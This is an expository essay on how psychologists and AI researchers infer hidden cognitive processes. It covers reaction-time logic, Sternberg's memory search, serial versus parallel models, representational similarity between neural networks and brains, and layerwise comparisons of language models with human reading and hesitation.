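Psychologists usually have several incomplete theories rather than two that reproduce human behaviour perfectly, and they try to eliminate some by looking at how people reach their answers. The textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* describes the main kinds of evidence in its chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*.

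#### Difficulty and time

If a theory of how people solve problems is right, people should find a problem harder when it takes more work under the theory. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders applied this idea to reaction times in the nineteenth century. He gave people a mild shock to the foot and timed how quickly they pressed a key. In a harder version, the shock could come to either foot, and each foot had its own key. If people took 200 milliseconds in the first task and 270 in the second, deciding between the feet would take 70 milliseconds. The subtraction works only if each stage starts after the previous one has finished and adding a stage leaves the others unchanged. By the 1890s, critics doubted both assumptions.

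Accuracy can also measure difficulty. In a 2022 study, very simple neural networks learned to predict rewards from combinations of cues. They did poorly when the reward depended on exactly one of two cues being present and the probability of reward was low. People were also less accurate in those conditions. This makes the networks a plausible model of how people learn such probabilities, but other systems could do poorly in the same conditions for different reasons.

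#### Errors

The types of mistakes can be more informative than the number. When people see letters very briefly, they mistake E for F or L more often than they mistake F or L for E. This makes sense if they recognise a letter by collecting its lines. E has a vertical line and three horizontal ones, so somebody who misses one horizontal line may see F, and somebody who misses two may see L. To make the opposite mistake, they would have to add a line that isn't there. If people instead compared whole shapes, the asymmetry would need another explanation, because E is as similar to F as F is to E.

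Buller rightly points out that errors can't help us choose between models that already copy everything people do, since those models copy the errors too. But most models are far from copying everything people do.

#### Intermediate states and verbal reports

Researchers can ask people to think aloud while they work on problems that take a while to solve. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave people the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. The last column is 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and there is a 1 to carry. The next column is L + L plus the carried 1, so R must be odd. A person who says this aloud reveals some of the states between the question and the answer.

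Newell and Simon used a recording of one person solving a puzzle to draw a graph of that person's 238 successive states of knowledge, including dead ends. They then wrote a program with 14 rules that accounted for about 80% of the graph. A program that solved the puzzle without matching the graph would be much weaker evidence about how that person solved it.

Verbal reports are less reliable when people explain what influenced them. Buller describes experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people consistently failed to report influences that had demonstrably affected their responses. Other people, who had only read a description of the experiment, predicted the same influences the participants reported. The participants were probably guessing what would affect someone in their position rather than remembering what had affected them.

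K. Anders Ericsson and Simon replied that people can report deliberate thinking while they are doing it, because traces of it are still in short-term memory. The DONALD puzzle seems to be such a case. But Buller thinks that even an accurate report leaves out the basic steps. Someone may truthfully report noticing that a rule of logic applied to two lines of a proof, but they can't report the smaller steps that led them to notice this, and many different algorithms could produce the same result.

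#### Changing what people believe

Reaction times can also reflect what people think they are supposed to do. In experiments by Stephen Kosslyn, people memorised a map, concentrated on one place and then moved their attention to another. They took longer when the second place was further away, as if they were scanning a picture. However, the instructions had told them to press a button when they "arrived". Liam Bannon repeated the result, then asked people only for the compass direction from the first place to the second. Distance no longer affected how long they took. If new instructions could remove the effect of distance, it could not have come from a fixed property of mental images.

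*Mental imagery* (Pylyshyn, 2002) illustrates the general problem with a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after the sequence long-short-long-short. The box is transmitting English words in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c", though an engineer who didn't know this might look for a circuit that produces it. If the box transmitted words from another language, the pattern could change without any change to the wiring.

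People may take longer to scan a longer distance in a mental image because they know that real journeys take longer and are imitating one. Similarly, a humanlike bias in a language model's answers may come from the training text rather than from how the model processes information.

### Sternberg's line

The classic attempt to infer hidden steps from reaction times is Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, the experiment in which people decide whether a digit was on a short list they have just seen. The average reaction time rises in a straight line as the list gets longer. Baylor University's *Searching Short-Term Memory*, a laboratory manual, gives the line as

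RT = 400 + 38n,

where n is the number of digits and the time is in milliseconds. A list of one digit takes 438 milliseconds and a list of six takes 628. The 400 milliseconds are the time people need just to respond, and each comparison adds 38. That is about 26 comparisons a second, which fits Sternberg's own estimate of 25 to 30.

Sternberg also compared lists that contained the digit with lists that did not. If people stopped as soon as they found a match, they would examine all six digits of a six-digit list when the answer was no, but only 3.5 on average when it was yes. Response times would then rise by 19 milliseconds per digit for "yes" and 38 for "no". They rose equally steeply for both answers, so Sternberg inferred that the search always continues to the end of the list (Corbin and Marquer, 2008, *Effect of a simple experimental control*).

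Buller treats this as a sign that the brain can be inefficient. But Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory* suggests that interrupting the search to answer could take longer than finishing it. Suppose checking for a match takes 30 milliseconds. On a six-digit list, a search that checks after every comparison would take an average of 238 milliseconds if the list contains the digit and 408 if it doesn't. A search that checks once, at the end, would take 258 in either case. Whether a search is wasteful depends on what else the system has to do, which is another reason to be careful with arguments from efficiency.

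### How a parallel search can look serial

Sternberg's explanation is a serial search, in which people compare one digit at a time. A parallel search, which compares all the digits at once, can produce the same line if the comparisons share a limited capacity. Suppose one comparison takes 38 milliseconds when it has the whole capacity. With six digits, each comparison gets a sixth of the capacity and takes six times as long. All six finish together after 228 milliseconds, which is when a serial search would finish the last one.

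This parallel search also explains why the lines for "yes" and "no" rise equally steeply, without the assumption that people keep searching after finding a match. All the comparisons finish at the same moment, so stopping at a match would save no time.

Real comparisons vary in how long they take, but the two searches can still match. Suppose a comparison is equally likely to finish in the next millisecond however long it has already been running. In the parallel search, each of n comparisons runs at 1/n of full speed, so each has 1/n of the usual chance of finishing in that millisecond. The chance that one of the n finishes is therefore the same as for a single comparison at full speed. When one does finish, the remaining comparisons share the capacity it was using, so the same reasoning applies to the next finish. The total times of the two searches then have the same distribution.

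The straight line doesn't show that the search is serial, but it does count against a parallel search with unlimited capacity, in which every comparison runs at full speed regardless of how many others there are. If each comparison in such a search took exactly 38 milliseconds, a list of six would take no longer than a list of one. If the times varied as just described, six comparisons would take about 93 milliseconds on average instead of 228, and the line would flatten as the list grew.

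Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011) write in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* that serial and parallel models are "shockingly hard to tell apart" in experiments. They say that researchers must also consider when the search stops, whether the comparisons depend on one another, and how much capacity there is. Earlier studies often confused these properties with whether the search is serial. For example, the laboratory manual's inference from a rising line to a serial search depends on assuming that a parallel search would have unlimited capacity.

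Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, maintains that researchers can and should distinguish the two. Many studies that claimed to have done so, according to *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, relied on weak experiments or results. A better experiment might slow down individual comparisons. Suppose that there are two digits, that each comparison normally takes 40 milliseconds, and that a researcher can make either one take 60. The search ends when both comparisons have finished, and these are the total times in milliseconds:

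| Kind of search | Neither slowed | One slowed | Both slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Parallel, full speed for each | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Parallel, shared capacity | 80 | 100 | 120 |

In a serial search the two delays add up, while in a parallel search at full speed the second delay adds no time. But a parallel search that passes unused capacity to the remaining comparison gives the same times as the serial one. A researcher would need other evidence about capacity, or a different experiment, to tell these two apart. The debate about Sternberg's own task continued for decades. Emory University reports that Sternberg reviewed the debate in 2016 and still considered a serial search of the whole list the best explanation.

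### Buller's condition

All these arguments treat time as a measure of mental work. Buller thinks this is justified only if each kind of mental step corresponds to a particular kind of brain process. Many philosophers deny that there is such a correspondence. They hold that every mental state is some brain state, but that the same kind of mental state could be one kind of brain state today and another tomorrow.

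Suppose that people take longer to solve problem 1 than problem 2. According to one theory, problem 1 takes 20 steps and problem 2 takes 10. In a rival theory, the numbers are reversed. The first theory seems to fit the times more simply, but the rival also fits them if the steps of problem 2 run on faster brain processes. Buller cites firing times of 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds for different types of neuron. If each step were one firing, problem 2's 20 fast steps would take 4 milliseconds and problem 1's 10 slow steps would take 5.

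Buller accepts that this becomes very unlikely if problem 1 takes longer for every person on every occasion, but says that such a regular result needs an explanation. The regularity would be an accident if any brain process could carry out any step, but there is reason to expect it if each kind of step has its own kind of brain process.

Researchers can directly compare how long people take to solve two problems only if the longer problem contains all the steps of the shorter one and some more. Otherwise, they have to say which brain process carries out each step and work out the expected times before the experiment. They could still change these assignments afterwards to save a theory, but a theory that needed no such changes would have an advantage, and any proposed sequence of processes would have to be one the brain can carry out.

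Sternberg's experiment meets this standard quite well. On his theory, searching six digits involves the same kind of comparison as searching five, done one more time. The straight line is therefore good evidence that each extra digit adds a constant amount of work, though it doesn't show how people arrange that work. Buller may also be asking for more than timing experiments need, since it might be enough for a step to take about the same time on each occasion, whichever brain cells carry it out. That is also an assumption about the brain, and reaction times alone can't fully test it.

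### When researchers can open one of the systems

Anderson thought that watching the brain at work would probably settle whether it represents information as pictures or propositions. Nobody can do this with a person, but researchers can come much closer with a language model if they have its weights. They can record every activation during a forward pass, change one, run the remaining layers and compare the results. They can then restore the original value and repeat the test with everything else unchanged. They also know from the model's design which calculations must finish before others can start, so they don't need reaction times to identify the serial parts of the computation.

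Mimicry is less of a problem when researchers can alter a system, because Anderson's proof guarantees only that two systems respond alike to the same stimuli, not to similar damage. In the picture model of the letter R, erasing a patch of the grid would leave a gap in any line that passed through it. In the propositional model, deleting a proposition might remove the length of one line and leave everything else intact. Researchers could also set that model's five directions to their upright values halfway through the rotation, and it would answer without any further turning. They couldn't do this to the picture model, because its grid has no such numbers to set.

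By examining Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity, researchers found that it adds by combining an estimate of the sum with the last digit. Such findings still require interpretation, because a layer's activations aren't labelled as working like a picture, a description or something else. Researchers have to propose what a pattern represents and then check whether changing it changes the later steps as expected. Networks with the same outputs can also have different inner layers, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

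Brain scans, electrodes and injuries provide some evidence of how people think, but nobody can record every neuron, alter one and run the same thought again. A researcher may therefore know a model's process in some detail but have only candidate processes for people. The model's process can be one of those candidates, and people's behaviour can count against it. For example, a person who carries when adding, but sometimes forgets to, should give answers that are ten too low, and only for sums that need a carry. A person who, like the model, combines an estimate with a correct last digit should sometimes be ten too high as well when the estimate is poor, and should make mistakes even on sums like 31 + 42, which need no carry. If people made only the errors expected from forgotten carries, they would probably not be adding as the model does. If they also made the other errors, the model's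 method would remain possible, along with every other method that predicts the same errors.

Researchers can also test psychologists' methods on a model whose internals are open to inspection. They could try to infer the model's process from its answers and errors alone, then look inside to check the inference. If a method often failed on models, researchers would have less reason to trust it with people. A method that worked on models could still fail with people, who might differ from models in ways that break the method's assumptions.

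## Does a similar representation mean a similar computation?

A language model and a brain may treat the same sentences as alike yet process them differently. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied networks small enough to analyse completely. They showed that two networks can give the same outputs from quite different representations, and different outputs from the same representation.

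### A worked example

Their networks have two tables of weights and no nonlinear step in between. The table W₁ turns an input x into a list of inner activations h, and W₂ turns h into the output y:

h = W₁x, y = W₂h.

We can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any table that has an inverse, without changing the output. The output becomes W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x, which equals W₂W₁x for every input x because Q⁻¹ undoes Q. Anderson's proof about mental images relies on the same kind of cancellation.

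Suppose the network's inputs are a cat, written (1, 0), and a hammer, written (0, 1). W₁ and W₂ both have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so they leave any input unchanged. Let Q have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so Q⁻¹ has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). In the new "mixed" network, the top inner unit adds the original network's two inner units together.

| | Original network | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
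| Inner activations for the cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Inner activations for the hammer | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Cosine between the two | 0 | 0.71 |
| Output for the cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Output for the hammer | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The cosine measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction. For the cat and the hammer, it is 0 in the original network and (1 × 1 + 0 × 1) / (1 × √2), or about 0.71, in the mixed one. Yet both networks give the same output for every input.

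Larger networks have much more freedom in how they represent their inputs. Braun and colleagues took a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, and chose weights that made the items' internal activations form the shape of an elephant. They also trained a nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its activations for 1,024 images formed a rough picture of two elephants. The adjusted network still put every training image in the same class as before.

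The reverse case keeps the original W₁ and swaps the rows of W₂. The output is now (0, 1) for the cat and (1, 0) for the hammer. If the two outputs stand for "animal" and "tool", this network classifies the cat as a tool and the hammer as an animal. Its inner layer is identical to the original's, so every similarity measure would give a perfect score.

Comparing all the layers would reveal this difference. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that networks with different outputs must have different representations somewhere, unless the last layer alone explains the difference. But a study that compares one layer with one brain area usually can't check what the rest of the brain does with that area's activity.

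### What narrows the choice of representation

The original and mixed networks are equally accurate, but the mixed one is less robust to small random errors in its weights. In this example, the average squared error that these cause in the output is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, apart from a tiny term that is the same for both networks. That sum is 4 for the original network and 6 for the mixed one, so the mixed network's error is about 50% larger. The smallest possible sum for any network that computes this output is 4, and in every network with that sum, the cosine between the cat and the hammer is 0.

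Braun and colleagues proved a general version of this. Among networks that solve a task equally well, those most robust to noise in the weights all have the same similarity matrix, which the training data determine completely. The networks with the smallest weights also share a matrix determined completely by the training data, but it can differ from that of the most robust networks.

Robustness to input noise doesn't narrow the choice in this way, because the original and mixed networks give the same output as each other for any input, noisy or not. They also do equally well on new examples, so you can't tell from good generalisation which of the two representations a network has.

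These results suggest why real systems might have similar representations even though they could have different ones. Connections in the brain are unreliable, and training a network from small initial weights tends to produce the kind of representation that the task determines. If so, part of the similarity comes from a shared need for robust or economical solutions, and a shared task alone would not produce it.

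Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the analysis to networks with one nonlinear inner layer. They found that changes that leave such a network's output exactly the same affect the representation in three ways: they add, copy or rescale units. For example, replacing the mixed network's top unit with ten copies, each with a tenth of the outgoing weight, keeps the output the same but raises the cosine between the cat and the hammer from 0.71 to 0.95.

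Spare units therefore make similarity scores easier to manipulate. For ten pictures, adding 44 units is typically enough to bring a network's similarity matrix arbitrarily close to a perfect match or a perfect mismatch with any other matrix, without changing what the network computes. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights again removes this freedom, and each feature then affects the similarity matrix according to how much it contributes to the output.

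### How this fits with the theorems about hard tasks

These results seem to contradict Yamins and Nayebi's theorems that hard tasks force networks to align, but the assumptions differ. In the worked example, mixing units doesn't change the output because there is no nonlinear step between the layers. In most networks, mixing units before a nonlinear step would change it. Yamins and Nayebi also exclude networks with duplicate units, whereas Theiss and colleagues study networks with more units than they need.

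The measures differ too. The original and mixed networks are weakly aligned by Yamins and Nayebi's standard, because Q converts one set of activations into the other exactly. Copying units also changes a similarity matrix but not a linear mapping.

Yamins and Nayebi accept the point about similarity matrices. They divide each matrix into a core that the task requires and a remainder that it doesn't, and show that the remainder can dominate the comparison. They propose removing the remainder before comparing. This is harder with brains, where electrodes may happen to record many similar neurons, which has the same effect as copying a unit.

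Theiss and colleagues argue that in real networks, a harder task doesn't necessarily leave fewer solutions if developers also build a larger model for it. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a model can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in each layer. Researchers could test this by removing units or retraining models with narrower layers to see how many units a task needs. If the theorems' conditions held throughout two networks, that would be strong evidence of a shared computation, but a high similarity score doesn't show that the conditions hold.

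### A definition under which similarity guarantees function

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that similar representations do guarantee similar function. They define similarity by the information that representations contain. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ of an input X are similar if

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0,

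which means that anyone who knows one of them would learn nothing more about the input from the other. They are functionally similar for a task if the same holds with the correct answer, Y, in place of X. When the input determines the answer, two representations with the same information about the input must also have the same information about the answer. The reverse is false. Two networks could identify makes of car equally well although only one of them keeps track of colour.

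By this definition, the original and mixed networks have perfectly similar representations, since Q and its inverse convert between them without loss. The network that calls the cat a tool also counts as functionally similar to the original. Almudévar and Ortega ask what the best possible readout could extract from a layer, while Braun and colleagues ask how a particular network uses that layer. Both results are correct, but only the second question concerns the computation a network performs.

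Without further limits, the definition is also very broad. A photograph and an encrypted copy contain the same information for anyone with the key, but recognising a face in the encrypted copy would take much more work. Almudévar and Ortega therefore limit how one representation may be converted into the other, for instance to rotations or weighted sums plus constants. Even weighted sums can be too flexible. Klabunde and colleagues note that when layers have more units than there are items, a measure that allows any such conversion may treat almost any two layers as equivalent. Testing a linear mapping on held-out items guards against this.

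Almudévar and Ortega tested the theory on 58 vision models and 12,459 pairs of layers. They joined the early part of one network to the late part of another with a small trained adapter, a method called stitching, and checked whether the combined network kept more than 95% of the accuracy. As two layers approached maximum similarity, the chance of passing this test approached 100%. Many pairs with low similarity also passed. All the comparisons were between networks of the same broad type, and none involved transformers. The guarantee also requires nearly perfect similarity, which comparisons between models and brains rarely find.

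### What high brain scores can come from

Another difficulty is that a model may predict brain recordings from information that has little to do with understanding language. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the recordings from Schrimpf and colleagues' study of language models. It focused on scans of people reading short passages, which GPT2-XL had predicted better than the other models had.

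Brain activity in a scanner changes slowly, so scans of neighbouring sentences look alike whatever the sentences mean. The earlier study had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, which often put a test sentence's neighbours in the training set. Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that used no information about the words, only which sentences were close together in the same passage. With random assignment, it predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. It also accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other.

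Keeping whole passages together removed this advantage and nearly reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. The middle layers, which had been the worst at predicting brain activity, were now the best. An untrained GPT2-XL still predicted some brain activity, but it added nothing to what a sentence's length and position in the passage already predicted. The model's representation reflects sentence length because the researchers add up the activations for all the words, so a longer sentence gives a larger total.

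Sentence length, position and fixed word meanings explained most of the trained model's score. Sentence structure and word meanings that depend on context added a small amount. This small amount is most relevant to whether models and people process sentences alike, because two systems can have the same word meanings but combine them differently.

Other studies suggest something similar. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that information about word position is important for brain scores, especially in models that see only the preceding words. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. However, neither surprisal nor a measure of how much each layer compresses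 information matched how brain scores changed across layers. The match between models and brain activity may therefore come mostly from stable word meanings.

Timing offers some evidence of a similar computation. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compares the order of a model's layers with the order in which brain responses to a word unfold. Larger models with more context matched the brain better in both timing and activity, and across models the two scores correlated at 0.54. The match in timing held for both predictable and unpredictable words. This is better evidence about processing than a single similarity score, because it concerns a sequence of states. But two systems could go through similar states in the same order and still use different operations to get from one state to the next.

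#### When a simple feature hides a difference

Similarity scores can also give simple features too much weight. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute several features of their inputs and found that the networks represented simple features more strongly than complex ones, even when they had learned both equally well.

Suppose eight pictures cover every combination of three properties: bright or dark, animal or not, edible or not. Network A tracks brightness and whether the picture shows an animal, while network B tracks brightness and whether it shows something edible. Both record brightness as 3 or −3 and the other property as 1 or −1. A difference in brightness therefore adds 36 to the squared distance between two pictures, while a difference in the other property adds only 4. Across all 28 pairs of pictures, the two networks' squared distances correlate at about 0.99.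 A researcher would probably call the networks almost identical, even though A can't distinguish an apple from an equally bright stone and B can't distinguish a cat from an equally bright hammer.

### Only brains align with brains

If simple or general features can produce a good score, very different models should often tie. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos. For most visual areas, several models with different designs and training were statistically about as good as the best one. With a linear mapping, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

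Höfling and colleagues then applied a stricter test. They used the activity of one area in one person's brain to predict every visual area in other people's brains, which gives each area a characteristic profile of scores. Suppose V1 predicts other people's V1 with a score of 0.5 and a later area with a score of 0.1. A model that scores 0.5 on both areas matches V1 as well as another person's V1 does, but its profile is wrong because it predicts the later area too well. It probably contains V1's information along with much that V1 lacks.

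The real profiles were very consistent from person to person, and no model matched that consistency. The V-JEPA 2 video models scored highest on the usual measures, but the new test ruled them out as models of most areas. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a model can be useful for predicting an area without working in a similar way.

Yamins and Nayebi emphasise a related finding, that early layers tend to match early brain areas best and later layers tend to match later areas. This favours the models, since the matching order would be surprising if they predicted the brain only because they contain so many features. The two findings are compatible, because a model's layers can be in the right order and still have the wrong profiles. Even a correct profile would still be a set of similarity scores, so it would rule out more of the alternatives without establishing a shared computation.

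### New tests of the Platonic hypothesis

Comparing artificial networks avoids noisy brain scans but has other problems. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives two reasons why raw similarity scores rise with model size. Wider layers produce more similarity by chance, and deeper models give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Correcting for both in 204 pairs of vision and language models reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and agreement about nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were.

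Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours match closely. Huh and colleagues had looked for each item's ten nearest neighbours among only 1,024 pictures and captions, where the closest match may not be very close. Koepke and colleagues kept the items but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million, and agreement between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two models of the same kind, such as two image models, kept agreeing as the collection grew, so models can pass the test.

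Agreement between images and text persisted when Koepke and colleagues scaled the neighbourhood with the collection, at 1% of its size. An image model and a language model might both place a photograph of a car among other cars, but the closest cars would share its pose in the image model and its make in the language model. Stronger language models and richer captions did not remove this difference.

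*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that convergence extends beyond small neighbourhoods. The researchers connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, then counted how many links two models shared. More capable models shared more links, but the agreement was weaker when the lengths of the links also had to match.

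*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* presents its result as a refinement of the original idea, which seems fair. Different models do learn similar broad groupings of things. But there are many ways a system could learn that cats are more like dogs than like hammers, so similar groupings are weak evidence about the computation that produced them.

### What interventions add

A similarity score describes what two systems contain. To find out what a representation does, researchers can change it and run the rest of the system. The original and mixed networks both output (0, 1) for the hammer, but setting the top inner unit to zero reveals a difference. The original still outputs (0, 1), because that unit was already at zero. In the mixed network, the activations change from (1, 1) to (0, 1), and the output changes from (0, 1) to (−1, 1).

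Changing a unit's value can also reveal that a similarity is irrelevant to the network's computation. For example, adding a unit that closely follows activity in some brain area but has no outgoing weight would raise the network's brain score, yet changing the unit's value would never affect the output. The unit would not represent anything for that network under the definition that requires later steps to use the information.

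*Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (2022) removes information about a linguistic property, such as tense, from a model's activations and measures how much worse the activations then predict brain recordings. This shows how much the prediction depends on that information, but not whether the model or the person uses it to understand a sentence.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) goes further by changing the models. The researchers trained some models to lose their match with brain recordings while keeping their ability to model language, and trained others in a way that preserved the match. The models that lost the match did worse on linguistic tasks in several combinations of models and datasets. So something that makes a model resemble the brain also seems to help it with language. But the training could have damaged information that both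 the model and the brain need, even if they use it differently. Interfering with both in comparable ways, as Tosato and colleagues propose, could help settle whether they use it similarly.

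## Do language models read and answer through the same steps as people?

Some people asked for the capital of Illinois think of Chicago, the state's largest city, before they remember Springfield. A language model that answers "Springfield" could also rank Chicago above Springfield partway through its forward pass. Hu, Lepori and Franke looked for such reversals in 18 language models, then tested whether changes from layer to layer help predict how people handle the same questions. They took the idea from dual-process theories in psychology, in which a quick intuitive answer comes first and slower thinking may correct it.

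### Reading a prediction from each layer

A language model normally converts only its last layer's activations into probabilities. Hu, Lepori and Franke used a method called the logit lens, which applies the same final step to earlier layers. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it skipped the layers in between. For each layer, they calculated

Δ = log p(correct answer) − log p(intuitive answer),

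using the first token of each answer. If Δ is above zero, Springfield is ahead of Chicago. A model with five layers might give these invented values:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The "change of mind" score measures how far the model moves away from its strongest preference for the wrong answer, which here is −2.0. A final value above zero counts as zero, so the score is 0 − (−2.0) = 2. If the final value had been −0.5, the score would have been 1.5. A model that never favoured Chicago would score 0. "Time to decision" is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead, here layer 4.

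Only some of the questions had a tempting wrong answer. Marseilles is unlikely to compete with Paris as the capital of France, for example, while a whale is a less typical mammal than a salmon is a fish. Other questions set a stereotype against a stated fact ("The carpenter is somebody's grandmother") or a person's beliefs against the logic of an argument. Models generally settled on the correct answer at a later layer when there was a tempting alternative. A tempting alternative also made them switch answers more on the capital and animal questions, but not on the stereotype or logic questions.

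On the capital-city questions with a tempting wrong answer, the smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the wrong answer at every layer, while the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, always favoured the right one. OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, switched from the wrong answer to the right one across its layers. Mid-sized models tended to have the highest change-of-mind scores even on questions with no tempting wrong answer, so competition between answers can't be the only cause of these reversals.

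### Comparing the layers with people's hesitation

In the second experiment, Hu, Lepori and Franke compared the models with people. For the capitals, 56 people typed their answers while the researchers logged every keystroke, including backspaces. In another version, 41 people chose between the two cities. For the animals, the researchers used an earlier study in which 108 people moved a mouse from the bottom of the screen to one of two categories in the top corners. Somebody who heads for "fish" and then turns towards "mammal" leaves a bent path, and the area between that path and a straight line is one measure of hesitation. For the logical arguments and the vision models' task, recognising distorted pictures, the researchers had people's accuracy and response times.

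A model's final probabilities already predict some of this behaviour, so the researchers tested whether changes across its layers add anything. They first predicted each human measure from how uncertain the model was at the final layer and how strongly it favoured the correct answer there. Then they added one measure of how the model's answer developed across layers, such as the change-of-mind score. This improved predictions of human behaviour in many combinations of model, task and human measure, and it also helped in many cases when the baseline used the middle layer instead of the final one. In many other combinations, the layer measures explained almost nothing.

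Larger models predicted people's behavior better on the logical arguments and when people chose between two cities, but smaller models did better on the animals. When people typed the capitals, further increases in size helped less and less.

#### What this says about people's steps

The results suggest that the same features of a question make it harder for models and people, which is also how Hu, Lepori and Franke interpret them. A shared process is a stronger claim, because two quite different systems could find the same questions hard. Chicago is more famous than Springfield, so it probably comes up more often both in training text and in people's lives. That could draw both systems towards Chicago and make Illinois harder for them than a state whose capital is its best-known city.

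A model's layers are also a poor substitute for time. A person who hesitates takes longer to answer, but a model performs the same operations whether Springfield becomes the leading answer at layer 4 or layer 40. The researchers compare summary measures, such as a model's change-of-mind score and the bend in a person's mouse path, rather than matching particular layers to particular moments in a person's thinking. They also leave open whether a forward pass is more like one person's thinking or an average over many people. If half of a group knew the capital immediately and the other half chose Chicago, the average would show a conflict that nobody in the group had experienced.

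The logit lens also assumes that the middle layers store information in the same format as the last layer, so it could miss an answer that the model stores in another format. Hu, Lepori and Franke repeated the analysis on some models with a "tuned lens", which learns a correction for each layer, and got similar results.

The comparison with people still rests on a correlation. Researchers could test it more directly by weakening the model's early preference for Chicago and checking whether the later layers reach Springfield sooner. They could then mention Chicago to people just before asking the question and see whether it slows them down, although the two interventions would be only loosely comparable.

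### Surprisal and reading time

Researchers have compared models and people much more extensively on reading. According to surprisal theory, a word's reading time rises in proportion to its surprisal, which is measured in bits and increases by one bit each time the word's probability halves. Suppose that after "I purchased a", a model gives "banana" a probability of 1/256, or 8 bits of surprisal, and "cassowary" 1/65,536, or 16 bits. If each bit adds 2 milliseconds, a typical estimate for GPT-2, people should take 16 milliseconds longer to read "cassowary".

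To test the theory, researchers measure how long people look at each word or, in self-paced reading, how long they take to press a key to reveal the next one. They predict these times from the length and frequency of the words, then add surprisal and see how much the prediction improves. They usually include the previous word or two, because a difficult word often slows people down on the words after it.

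Surprisal improves the prediction for ordinary text, which is good evidence that unpredictable words are hard for people. But context may also affect people in ways that don't depend on probabilities, as Nair and Phillips argue.

#### Why better predictors became worse models of readers

Until about 2022, language models that predicted the next word better also predicted people's reading times better. In studies of newer models, this relationship reversed. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that the newer models predict words much better than people can.

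One reason is that models remember so much of what they were trained on. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model might give "Tupelo" a probability of 0.9, which is a surprisal of 0.15 bits. A reader who doesn't know the answer might give it a probability closer to 1/1,000, or about 10 bits. The model would then underestimate this reader's time on the word by about 20 milliseconds. Consistent with this explanation, readers find proper names much more surprising than models do, and the gap is wider for larger models. Training a model on some biology or physics textbooks makes it better at predicting how experts in those subjects read, but too much of this training makes it worse.

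Models also have nearly perfect access to earlier words in the text. When a passage repeats, they can give the repeated words probabilities close to one. People reading the same passage a second time speed up less than they would if they remembered it word for word. People are also more likely than models to accept "The keys on the table is rusty", because the nearby word "table" interferes with their memory of the subject.

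Oh and Linzen recommend training models on amounts of text closer to what people encounter, removing facts that most readers don't know, and limiting the models' access to earlier words. They also suggest rewarding predictions that are close in meaning, so that a model that can't identify Elvis's birthplace would still predict a plausible city. They call the evidence for their diagnosis preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary texts, which don't control for what readers know or remember. They propose experiments in which people report which facts they already knew, or read stories that require remembering a list.

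Weakening a language model's memory can make it better or worse at predicting how long people take to read. In *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2026) gave transformers a memory that quickly loses the exact words. The models learned language better but predicted reading times worse. Other studies have improved the predictions by making models pay more attention to recent words, so the kind of forgetting probably matters.

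If Oh and Linzen are right, people and models both depend on predictability but use very different memories to make their predictions. Their processes would then differ even when their predictions agree.

### Early layers, late layers and the speed of reading

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, suggest that researchers underestimated larger models by looking only at their last layer. They calculated surprisal from every layer of 21 models and compared it with 15 sets of human data. An earlier layer often predicted the human data better than the last one. When they used each model's best layer, larger models usually predicted the data at least as well as smaller ones.

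In several of the reading datasets where larger models had looked worst, about 80% of the inner layers of models with over a billion weights beat the best last-layer score in the same model family. Picking the best layer could favour larger models because they have more layers to choose from, but a few chance high scores can't explain a share that large.

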